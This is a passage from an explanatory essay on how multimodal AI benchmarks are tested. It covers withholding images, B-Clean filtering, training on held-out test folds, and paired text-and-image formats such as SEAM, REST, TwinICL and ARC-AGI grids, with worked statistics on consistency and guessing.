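The nine raw shares average 63% and the corrected ones average 47%, so luck explains a good part of the effect but leaves a lot unexplained. Asadi and colleagues say that on every benchmark, every model scored more points without images than it gained from having them. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM or MicroVQA. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest score without them, so its lead did not come from being better at answering without images. It may have been more willing than the others to say it couldn't answer.

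ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of the X-rays. Alibaba had released the model about nine months before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

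The small model must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. But it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists had not. Its success shows that a model can top this benchmark without the X-rays, but not that the other models got their scores that way.

### Telling a model to guess

In the experiments above, the models were not told that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also ran a version in which they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and the reason for it. With this instruction, its scores fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

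This is odd, because the model had the same information about the question both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that there are two modes of answering: a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the wording, while one that assumes there is an image also draws on patterns absorbed from similar questions. They did not look inside the model to test this, and the result comes from one model and one wording of the instruction. The request for a reason might have lowered the scores by itself.

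Another of their results fits the idea of absorbed patterns. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset. The name gives no information about any particular question, but it could help a model whose training data included the dataset. The prompts in the main experiment also named the datasets, so the no-image scores from that experiment may be higher than they would be if the prompts had left the names out.

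The wording of a no-image test is therefore part of its format. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and telling a model to guess. They will miss some of these questions if the model does better when it assumes the image is there.

### Removing the question as well

Withholding only the image doesn't show whether the remaining clues are in the question or in the list of answers. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, separated the two by testing 14 models in four conditions on the benchmarks ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench.

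| Condition | Image | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Question only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Options only | No | No | Yes |

The options stay in every condition because the model needs something to choose from. If models score above chance with the options alone, the options contain clues to the answer, perhaps because only the right one is plausible. The increase in score when the question is added shows how much the question helps without the image.

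To describe a single question, Zhang and colleagues estimate the probability that a typical model answers it correctly in each condition. Call these *p*ᵥₜ with the image and question, *p*ᵥ with the image only, *p*ₜ with the question only and *p*₀ with the options only. They then calculate four numbers:

either one is enough: min(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ) − *p*₀

the image is enough: *p*ᵥ − max(*p*ₜ, *p*₀)

the question is enough: *p*ₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*₀)

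both are needed: *p*ᵥₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ).

A question's label comes from the largest of its four numbers. Suppose models get a question right 90% of the time with everything, 30% with the image only, 80% with its wording only and 25% with the options only. The four numbers are 0.05, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The largest is 0.5, which labels the question as answerable from its wording alone. A test of whether models can combine pictures and words should consist mostly of questions that need both.

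Zhang and colleagues compared their labels with labels from human answers. For 1,000 questions from each benchmark, five people tried to answer with only the image and options, and five with only the question and options. The researchers counted a source as enough if most of the five answered correctly. Labels based directly on the differences in the models' scores matched the human labels 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random labels. Labels from the full method, which also estimates how much information about the answer the image and text each contain, matched 61.3% of the time.

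That leaves almost four labels in ten wrong by the human standard, which is itself imprecise because people vary in what they know and agreed only moderately. Weak models also cause errors. If none of them can read a molecular diagram, they will fail with the image alone, and the question can seem to need both sources even though a chemist would need only the diagram. Results from the four conditions are more reliable for describing a whole benchmark than for classifying a single question.

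### A correct blind answer is not proof of a bad question

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with Wyoming highlighted. Anyone who knows the capital can answer from the question. People can also answer from the map and the list of cities, without reading the question. Another example asks which pest is damaging a rose bud. The photograph shows clustered insects typical of aphids, but a gardener might choose aphids from the words alone. When a model answers such a question correctly without the picture, the no-image test shows that the model didn't need the picture, though it may still use the picture when it has one.

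Some correct answers given without the image are lucky guesses, while others come from knowledge that a competent person would use too. Brown and colleagues give the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator, which a model can answer from knowing the usual size of refrigerators. Doctors likewise use a patient's history and the frequency of each disease along with the scan. A written case description that settles the diagnosis is therefore legitimate evidence in a test of diagnosis from all the available evidence, but it undermines a test of reading scans because a model can answer without using the scan.

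Whether to keep a question therefore depends on what the test is for, as does whether examiners should read a passage aloud. Brown and colleagues leave this decision to the benchmark's designer, who may rewrite a question, change the mix of answers or accept that some questions don't need the image.

### Dropping every question a model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter repair, called B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models. The researcher

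1. gives each model the whole benchmark without the images and records which questions it gets right;
2. removes every question that at least one of the models got right;
3. gives all the models the remaining questions with the images, and compares those scores.

B-Clean's optional second-to-last step is to train a text-only model on the questions already removed and any available training set, then remove any remaining questions that model can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step when they applied B-Clean to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

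B-Clean removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA. These percentages don't measure how many questions were faulty, because the method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If a benchmark had only sound four-option questions that no model could answer without the image, each model would guess wrong with probability 0.75. Four models guessing independently would all be wrong on about 32% of the questions (0.75⁴), and B-Clean would remove the other 68%. With more models, it would remove even more.

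With the three models that Asadi and colleagues used, pure guessing would remove 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of four-option questions and 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of five-option ones. The actual figures are well above these, so the benchmarks do contain many questions that models can answer without the images. A rough calculation separates the two groups. If the models always guess, and guess independently, on the questions that really need an image, then

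share kept = (share needing the image) × (chance that all three guess wrong).

B-Clean kept 24.7% of MMMU-Pro. Dividing that by 0.75³, or 0.42, gives an estimate that 59% of the questions needed the image and 41% could be answered without it. The same calculation puts the share answerable without the image at about 50% for MedXpertQA-MM and 55% for MicroVQA. On these assumptions, B-Clean kept 428 MMMU-Pro questions that needed the image and removed nearly 590 others that also needed it. The real loss was probably smaller, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same guesses. The share answerable without the image would then be higher.

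| Benchmark | Removed by B-Clean | Expected from guessing alone | Estimated share not needing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 58% | 41% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 49% | 50% |
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 49% | 55% |

Asking each question several times would reduce the waste. A random guesser has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting a four-option question right three times in a row. The researcher would have to shuffle the options each time, because otherwise a model that always picks B would be right every time on any question whose answer is B.

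The scores on the cleaned benchmarks also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing, even though it had the images. This is partly because B-Clean keeps only questions that all three original models got wrong without the image. If GPT-5.1 gives the same answer again with the image, it will be wrong again. A new model that had no part in the cleaning would not have this disadvantage, so comparing it with the original three would be unfair to them. Asadi and colleagues also advise against that comparison, but their reason is that B-Clean may leave in some questions that don't need the image.

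After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The two models that swapped were then only 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. With about 400 to 500 questions left, each score has a standard error of roughly two points, so neither reversal is good evidence that one model interprets images better than the other.

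### Training on the test set

A no-image test finds what a model can already answer from the text. It can't find patterns that no tested model has learned yet but that a future one might. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers deliberately train a text-only model on their own test before they release it. Normally this would be cheating, because a student who has studied the exam paper can repeat the answers. Cross-validation avoids the problem by always testing the model on questions it has not studied:

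1. The designer removes the images and splits the questions into five random groups.
2. A text-only model trains on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the groups.
3. The model answers the fifth group.
4. The designer starts again with a fresh copy of the model and a different group held out, until every question has had its turn.

The average result estimates how well a model could score by learning patterns in the test. Subtracting the score the same model got before training leaves the part it learned from the test. Each question also gets its own score, which for multiple-choice questions is the probability the trained model gave to the correct option. Questions with high scores are worth inspecting.

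Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
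| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.)

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which changed most, both generate their questions from templates, and such questions tend to repeat the same patterns. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase is closer in none of 42, so a model can learn to answer "books" without judging distance.

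On MMMU the training made almost no difference. But OpenAI's GPT-4o got 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images, more than twice what guessing would give if each had four options. It probably answered them from general knowledge, which a seven-billion-parameter model has less of and can't pick up from a few hundred exam questions. The training changed the MMMU score by −0.7 points when Brown and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct option, but by +5.4 when they counted how often the model's top choice was correct.

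MMStar's designers selected its questions to require vision. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would have seemed about equally sound on an ordinary no-image test. Training revealed a difference between them, raising the model's score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

Even a model that never studies the answers to a test can study questions from the same source. Brown and colleagues trained a vision-language model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but with different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7), so nearly all of the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning could be achieved without seeing the videos.

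To repair VSI-Bench, the researchers wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. The trained model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with them fell only from 57.1 to 48.7, so its gain from the videos grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. As a control, they removed the same share of questions at random, and the gain stayed at 12.4 on average. B-Clean has no such control, so it is harder to tell how much its cleaning achieved beyond shrinking the benchmark.

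An automatic filter, which repeatedly removes the most predictable questions and measures again, worked better than random removal but worse than the handwritten filters. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the largest change from training had no more effect than removing 100 at random, as expected for a test with few learnable patterns.

Removing questions also changes what a test covers. The filters took out 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Filtering can remove part of what a benchmark is meant to measure, so Brown and colleagues released the shorter version as a separate test.

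### A benchmark that collapses without its pictures

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on which models score close to zero without the image. It has 522 tasks, each with its own photograph or video, about things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit into a gap or why someone has stopped running for a bus. Reviewers rejected tasks whose answers were plainly visible, and accepted only 15% of the 3,466 that annotators wrote. Models answer in their own words, and another model checks the answer against a list of required points. A lucky guess is much less likely to succeed in this format than when there are four options to choose from.

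People got 93.1% of the tasks right. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra got 6.6% overall, 2.4% on the photograph tasks and 11.7% on the video tasks.

GPT-6 Astra had three attempts at each task. Without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. Many of those passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower had passed in front of a boat or behind it. If the model had been guessing between two answers on all 67 tasks, we would expect it to pass about one in seven of them, or nearly ten, on all three attempts. The actual number was lower, so the passes without media are no evidence that the model knew the answers. A few questions did contain clues. When asked what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, the model correctly suggested a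 flash flood or mudslide, then invented uprooted trees as evidence.

The 6.6% may be a little low, because the instructions in the blind condition told the model not to guess and to say when it lacked information. Asadi and colleagues let their models assume that an image was there, and GPT-5.1 scored higher that way than when it was told to guess. A fair comparison would use the same instructions for both benchmarks. But the difference in instructions would have to have a very large effect to explain the gap between keeping an eighth of the score and keeping 70% to 80% of it.

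### Hard questions may still not need the picture

*KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 3,466 questions from Korean civil service, technical and other exams. It is difficult even for strong models, and the best open-weight model scored 42.05%. The researchers began with 68,214 questions, gave them to four vision-language models in turn, and removed whatever each one got right. This filter resembles B-Clean, but it selects for difficulty because it removes any question a model can answer, not only those a model can answer without the image.

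The filter probably removed many questions with obvious clues in the text, since a model that can answer from the words alone will usually also answer correctly with the picture. But a question can also remain because it requires obscure knowledge. In one example, a model read a table of vehicle regulations correctly but then confused two categories in Korean law. A low score on such questions is weak evidence about a model's vision, and neither the filter nor the low scores can show that KMMMU would pass a no-image test.

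The filter also discarded some questions because of lucky guesses. The first of the four models, Phi-3.5-Vision, removed 27% of the original questions, hardly more than the roughly 25% that random guessing would remove from a set of four-option questions.

Lee and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by keeping the image and changing the words. They took 200 questions that depend on knowledge of Korea and translated the questions and answer options into English. GPT-5's score fell from 42.5% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 58.0% to 40.0%. Gemini got 38 questions right only in Korean and two only in English. The researchers think translation removed legal and administrative terms the models needed and broke the link between the question and the Korean text in the image. Whatever the cause, part of the score depended on wording that matched the image, and removing the image would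 not have revealed this.

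## Experiments that give the same problem as text and as an image

A *paired-format test* gives a model the same problem in two or more forms and compares the answers. Withholding an image shows how much of a score depends on it, while a paired-format test shows how the model would do if the same information were given in words. Lott's Mensa experiment was an early, informal example. Lott wrote the descriptions by hand, so their wording may have given away part of the solution. Later studies mostly avoid this problem by using software to produce both forms from the same data.

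### Accuracy and consistency

A paired-format test measures the difference in accuracy between the forms and the *consistency rate*, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer in every form. Equal accuracy can hide a lot of disagreement. For example, a model could answer five of ten questions correctly as text and only the other five correctly as images. Its accuracy would be 50% in both forms, but its consistency rate would be zero.

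| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both forms | 7 | 5 |
| Right only as text | 0 | 2 |
| Right only as an image | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong in both forms | 3 (same wrong answers) | 1 (different wrong answers) |
| Accuracy as text | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy as images | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency rate | 100% | 50% |

Neither model shows a gap in accuracy, but the format decides whether model B is right on four of the ten questions.

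A consistency rate is hard to interpret alone, because accurate models agree with themselves often just by being right. Let *p* and *q* be a model's accuracy in the two forms and *k* the number of options per question. If its answers in one form had nothing to do with its answers in the other, we would expect

chance consistency = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*k* − 1).

The first term is the probability of being right both times, and the second is the probability of picking the same wrong option both times. For model B this gives 0.49 + 0.03, or 52%, so its 50% is about what two unrelated students with the same average would produce. There is also a ceiling:

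highest possible consistency = 1 − |*p* − *q*|.

A model that is 20 points more accurate with text must change its answer on at least 20% of the questions.

A model may also change its answer when someone asks the same question twice or rewords it slightly, even if both versions are text. To measure how much disagreement the change of format causes, a researcher would need to compare the disagreement between the text and image versions with the disagreement between two text versions.

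### Chess, chemistry, music and graphs

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, took problems from four fields in which people already use both a written notation and a picture.

| Field | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A line of letters and numbers listing the pieces on each row | A diagram of the board |
| Chemistry | A string of symbols for atoms and bonds | A structural diagram |
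| Music | Letters and numbers for notes and their lengths | Sheet music |
| Graph theory | A matrix of 0s and 1s showing which points connect | Points joined by lines |

The test has 16 tasks, each with 200 four-option questions. Every question can be solved from the text alone or the image alone. The researchers gave the test to 21 models, and the larger ones did better with text. The table shows five of the models, with chance and ceiling values from the formulas above.

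| Model | Text | Image | Same answer | Chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 54% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 37% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 34% | 93% |

None of these models gets more than a third of the way from the consistency expected by chance to the highest possible consistency. Even this may overstate how similarly a model handles the two forms, because some questions are easy in any form and raise the agreement. Tang and colleagues, who used a similar chance calculation, concluded that larger models are more consistent mainly because they are more often right.

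The gap between text and image scores depends heavily on the field. In music, GPT-5 got 80.6% right from text but only 34.3% from sheet music, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In chess, it did slightly better with the diagram (74.6% against 71.0%), while all five Claude models did better with the notation. An overall "text advantage" averages over the fields the researchers chose, so a test with more chess and less music would have produced a smaller advantage.

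The models also received both forms at once. In graph theory, GPT-5 scored 99.9% with both, compared with 79.1% with the matrix alone and 68.4% with the drawing alone. If its errors in the two forms had been independent, at least one form would have given the right answer about 93% of the time, so the model seems to have done more than pick the better of two answers. It may have checked one form against the other. Claude Opus 4.1's score, however, fell from 97.4% with the matrix alone to 93.6% with both.

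Tang and colleagues looked for causes in both the text and the image versions. In the written notations, they suspected the way models split text into tokens. Two neighbouring white pawns appear in chess notation as "PP", which a model may receive as one token instead of two. When they retested Qwen2.5-VL-72B with one token per piece, its chess accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the new tokens were clearer but less familiar, and that the two effects cancelled out. If so, the experiment can't show how much the original tokens lowered accuracy, because a model would have to train on the new ones first.

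Models reported connections that weren't there in graph drawings when the border between two image patches fell near a crossing of lines. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the pictures upside down changed accuracy by about three points at most, so the drawing style is unlikely to have caused the gap between text and image accuracy.

### The same words, typed and photographed

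A simpler way to make a pair is to save a written question as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test called REST. Its questions come from MMLU (a broad exam), the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), a set of mathematical word problems, and 150 newly generated puzzles in which the model solves a few equations. Fifteen models received each question as text, as an image, and with part in text and part in an image.

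A model may misread the text in an image, so the researchers also asked each model to copy it out, and based their main results on questions where the model got every letter and digit right. They also left out long questions and complicated formulas. This control changed little. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all three forms on 90.7% of questions, with or without the control. The smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest rate, 6.6%.

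The control is imperfect because copying and solving were separate requests, so a model that copied a number correctly may still have misread it when solving the problem. But models would have to misread much more often when solving than when copying for misreading to explain this much inconsistency.

REST also includes a real case of equal accuracy hiding disagreement. InternVL3-14B, an open-weight model, got 82.9% of the MMLU questions right as text and 83.0% as images. Yet it solved 90.0% of them in at least one form and only about 74% in all three. van Sprang and colleagues measure this with a *cross-modality failure rate*:

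failure rate = (solved in some forms but not all) / (solved in at least one form).

The rate was 17.8% for InternVL3-14B on MMLU, and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.7% over the four sets. Unlike the consistency rate, this measure excludes questions the model never solves, so a model can't improve its result by repeating the same wrong answer.

The models may do better with text on the older questions because those questions appeared as text in their training data. The equation puzzles are new, so this can't explain the results on them. The researchers conclude from these puzzles that models are inherently better with text, but the scores are mixed. Nine of the 15 models did better with text and six with images, and several of the differences amount to one or two puzzles out of 150. The Gemma models had large text advantages (8 and 18 points), while InternVL3-2B scored 14.0% with text and 33.3% with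 images.

Having a model transcribe the image before solving the problem did not reliably help either. It raised Phi-4's score on the science questions by 9 points but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's score on MMLU by 13. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and turned off extended reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so these three models might be more consistent in ordinary use.

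### Fonts, colours and chessboards

An extended version, REST+, turns each of 1,085 MMLU questions into ten images with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's consistency was 85.8% on REST's MMLU questions but 67.6% on REST+. Most of this fall could come from the larger number of versions rather than from the visual changes. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently in each version, it will give that answer in all three REST versions 86% of the time (0.95³), but in all eleven REST+ versions only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). Consistency rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

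The reading control helps separate the effect of low resolution on reading from its effect on solving the problem. At the lowest resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied only 57% of the images perfectly, and its consistency was 54%, compared with 76% at the highest resolution. On the images it had copied perfectly, its consistency was 79% at the lowest resolution and 77% at the highest, so reading errors explained the whole drop. Even when GPT-5-mini had copied the text correctly, its consistency fell from 84% to 75% at the lowest resolution, so blurry text seems to have interfered with solving the problem as well.

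The fonts made little difference. Most models seemed to do better with coloured text than with black, but the evidence is weak. Each question appeared in only one of the six colours, so each colour's score comes from a different set of at most 181 questions, with a standard error of roughly two to four points. With six colours, at least one would often beat black by chance.

van Sprang and colleagues also looked inside the open models. They showed each model 1,000 pictures of objects, along with the objects' names as text and as pictures of text. They then checked whether the model's internal representation of a picture, a long list of numbers, was closest to its representation of the matching name. Models that matched more pairs this way were also more consistent on REST. This fits the idea that inconsistency arises because a model stores images and text differently, but better training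 could produce both results, and the researchers say that the causal question is still open.

The final experiment used yes/no questions about chess positions, such as whether a bishop could capture a pawn. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly when the position was given as text, 94.0% when it was a computer-drawn diagram, and 61.5% when it was a photograph of a real board. Switching from a diagram to a photograph lowered this model's accuracy far more than switching from text to a diagram, so "image" is too broad a category for a general claim about format.

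### Learning a rule from examples

The tests so far tell the model what to do, whereas puzzles like Mensa's require the solver to infer the rule. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) tests this ability with paired formats. Each of its 38 tasks applies a hidden rule to a row of simple shapes. If the rule is to select the second of five, for example, the answer to "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". The model sees up to 16 solved examples and then a new row. The rows appear either as names or as pictures, and the answers are always text, so only the form of the input changes.

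The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With 16 examples, all six scored 12 to 29 points higher with names than with pictures (20 on average). The table shows scores for one model from each family.

| Type of task | Gemma 4 31B, text | Gemma 4 31B, images | Qwen3.5-27B, text | Qwen3.5-27B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a shape | 95.1% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 51.6% |
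| Comparing shapes | 65.0% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 61.0% |
| Counting | 95.3% | 68.9% | 89.8% | 73.3% |
| Rearranging the row | 57.4% | 16.0% | 52.3% | 21.8% |

In six of the ten tasks, the model had to work out which two neighbouring shapes to compare, and accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing with both text and images. The small gap between formats in the comparison tasks therefore doesn't mean that the models handled those pictures well. A test can't reveal a difference between formats if it is too hard or too easy.

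To look for causes, Xue and colleagues chose five tasks with large gaps and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They sometimes stated the rule and sometimes gave other kinds of help.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen, text | Qwen, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, no examples | 100% | 81.0% | 97.6% | 45.4% |
| The rule and 16 rows without answers | 100% | 65.8% | 97.0% | 54.6% |
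| The rule and 16 solved examples | 100% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
| 16 solved examples only | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |
| Examples and a hint to look for a shared rule | 84.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Examples, hint and extended reasoning | 100% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| Examples, hint, reasoning and captions for the pictures | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

Both models were less accurate with images than with text even when they were given the rule and shown only one row, so the difficulty does not come only from learning by example. GPT-5.4 scored 19 points lower with images in that condition and 8.4 points lower when it had to infer the rule. The gap shrank because its text score fell, not because it used the images better. When it had only the examples, GPT-5.4 scored 27% with text and 20% with images on the task of selecting the second shape.

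With the hint and extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 99% from the pictures alone, so its earlier errors did not come from a fixed limit of its vision. Qwen's score with images stayed at 61.8% until the researchers added captions naming the shapes in order. This suggests that Qwen had trouble reading the shapes and their order from the pictures, but it doesn't show that Qwen learned to do so, because the captions are essentially the text version. The researchers selected these tasks for their large gaps between text and image scores, so the results may not hold for the other 33 tasks.

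### What a coloured grid loses in each form

The ARC-AGI puzzles show most clearly what each form costs. Take a small grid in which 0 is black, 2 is red and 4 is yellow:

```
0 0 2 0 0
0 0 2 0 0
0 0 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 4 0 0 0
```

In a picture of this grid, a person sees a red bar at once. In the text, four other digits separate each 2 in the bar from the next, and in a grid 30 cells wide, the largest size ARC allows, the distance can be about 60 tokens. However, the text gives the exact colour and position of every cell. For example, the second digit of the last row is a 4.

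The picture keeps the layout but can make single cells harder to locate. Suppose each cell is 12 pixels wide and the model cuts the image into patches of 16 pixels. The yellow cell runs from pixel 12 to pixel 24, so 4 pixels of its width fall in one patch and 8 in the next, and both patches also contain some black. To place the cell in the second column, the model has to combine the two patches correctly. The red bar is also split between patches, but it remains a vertical stripe.

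anokas measured the cost of longer text in December 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3. Doubling every row and column of a puzzle makes its grids four times as large and leaves the rule nearly the same. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved, it solved only 8 in the enlarged form. Luck doesn't explain the drop. An earlier run by ARC's organisers had recorded 57 puzzles as solved by o1-mini, and the 39 were those it solved again on the first try, so it would probably have solved most of them a third time. But the enlarged puzzles also required answers four times as long, and the model may have understood some of them and then failed to write out the grid.

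The order of the text mattered too. In earlier work, anokas and colleagues as much as doubled the scores of LLaMA and GPT-4 by letting them attempt the puzzles both row by row and column by column. Models before o3 had trouble once a puzzle's examples contained more than about 512 cells, while o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. Many ARC puzzles have around 1,000, so part of o3's jump on the benchmark (it solved 366 of 400 public puzzles) may have come from handling longer grids rather than better reasoning. Those models are now old, but the example shows that steady progress can look sudden when a test's format holds models back until they can handle it.

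In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) encoded grids from five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in four text formats and as images of several sizes. They asked a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the grids. A perfect description scored 100, and they subtracted points for missing or invented features. Average scores ranged from 71 to 86 for the text formats and from 43 to 60 for the image sizes.

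The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. When the text listed the grid by rows, the model placed a green cell one column off. When the text listed it by columns, the model placed other cells one row off. With images, the model sometimes described a single cell as a block of two or four, as one would expect if patches blur the edges of cells.

Wen and colleagues also recommend cells about one and a half patches wide, but their results vary too much between runs to rank image sizes. In two runs at that size, the model scored 90 and 50 on one puzzle, and −33 and 45 on another. The coloured cells also had coordinates printed inside them, so the model was partly reading text.

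### Pictures for finding the rule, text for applying it

A larger study suggests that neither text nor images are better for the whole puzzle. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) split each of the 400 puzzles in the original ARC-AGI evaluation set into two steps, finding the rule and applying it. To test the first step, they had a model state the rule after seeing the examples as text or as images, then apply it using text. To test the second, they kept the rule found from images and showed the model the grids as text or as images.

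| Model | Rule found from text | Rule found from images | Rule applied with text | Rule applied with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Using images to find the rule raised each model's score by 3 to 3.5 points, or 12 to 14 puzzles, but using images to apply the rule lowered scores by 7 to 20.5 points. Chance could explain the gain in any one model, but it appeared in all three. The loss is too large to attribute to chance for Gemini and o4-mini. In one example, GPT-4o gave the rule as selecting the most common number when the puzzle was presented as numbers. It gave the correct rule, which was to keep the large connected blocks, when the puzzle was presented as coloured grids.

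This pattern matches the difficulties with the small grid above. Finding a rule often depends on noticing a shape, which text breaks up, while applying the rule means getting every cell right, which images make harder. A test that gives the whole puzzle in one form combines the two effects, so o4-mini's 20.5-point loss would hide its 3-point gain. Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a method that uses images to find the rule and text to apply it.

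The drop in accuracy with images also depends on the system. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. The model takes a picture of a grid and produces another picture as its answer. Before answering each new puzzle, it trains a little more on that puzzle's examples. It scored 60.4% on the original benchmark, close to average human performance and competitive with leading language models of the time. Images of ARC grids therefore contain enough information for exact answers, and the losses in Zhang and colleagues' study reflect how those models process pictures, not a general weakness of presenting the puzzles as pictures.

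### Different questions in each form

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a 1996 IQ test with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles, but did not give the same problem as both text and an image. Differences between the questions could therefore explain most of its 22-point gap between text and visual scores. Petrova reports that GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right but only 53% of the numerical ones, a 26-percentage-point difference between two kinds of question that need no pictures. Converting the scores to IQs adjusts for how hard each section is for people, but a model's strengths may differ from theirs.

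The results are also out of date. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, all released by early 2024, but the paper came out in August 2025 and the news coverage in June 2026.

### Can two forms ever be equivalent?

Even carefully matched text and image versions of a problem may not contain quite the same information. In chess, a king and a rook can make a joint move called castling, but only if neither has moved before. The written notation in Tang and colleagues' test records whether each player may still castle. A picture of the board does not, because a king and rook on their starting squares may have moved away and come back. The picture also doesn't always show whether a player may capture a pawn *en passant*, which depends on the previous move. Tang and colleagues say that this affects very few of their questions. A designer could remove the problem by deleting those details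 from the text or printing them beside the board.

Pictures can also add information. A drawing of a graph has to give each point a position, which the matrix does not. The positions have no mathematical meaning, but a drawing that keeps connected points close together makes it easy to see when the graph has two separate parts. With the matrix, a solver has to trace the connections one by one. The matrix makes it easier to check whether two particular points connect, because the solver only has to look at one cell. Since the two forms can require different amounts of work even when they contain the same facts, a gap in accuracy does not necessarily indicate a defect in the model.

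Tang and colleagues set a higher standard, arguing that an intelligent solver could translate between the forms, as a chemist might sketch a molecule from its written formula, and so should give the same answers in both. This is fair to ask of a model that has time to reason and writes down its steps. But people would probably also be inconsistent on these tests, since few chess players could find a good move from a line of notation as reliably as from a board. Giving experts the same pairs would show how much of the models' inconsistency comes from the notations themselves.

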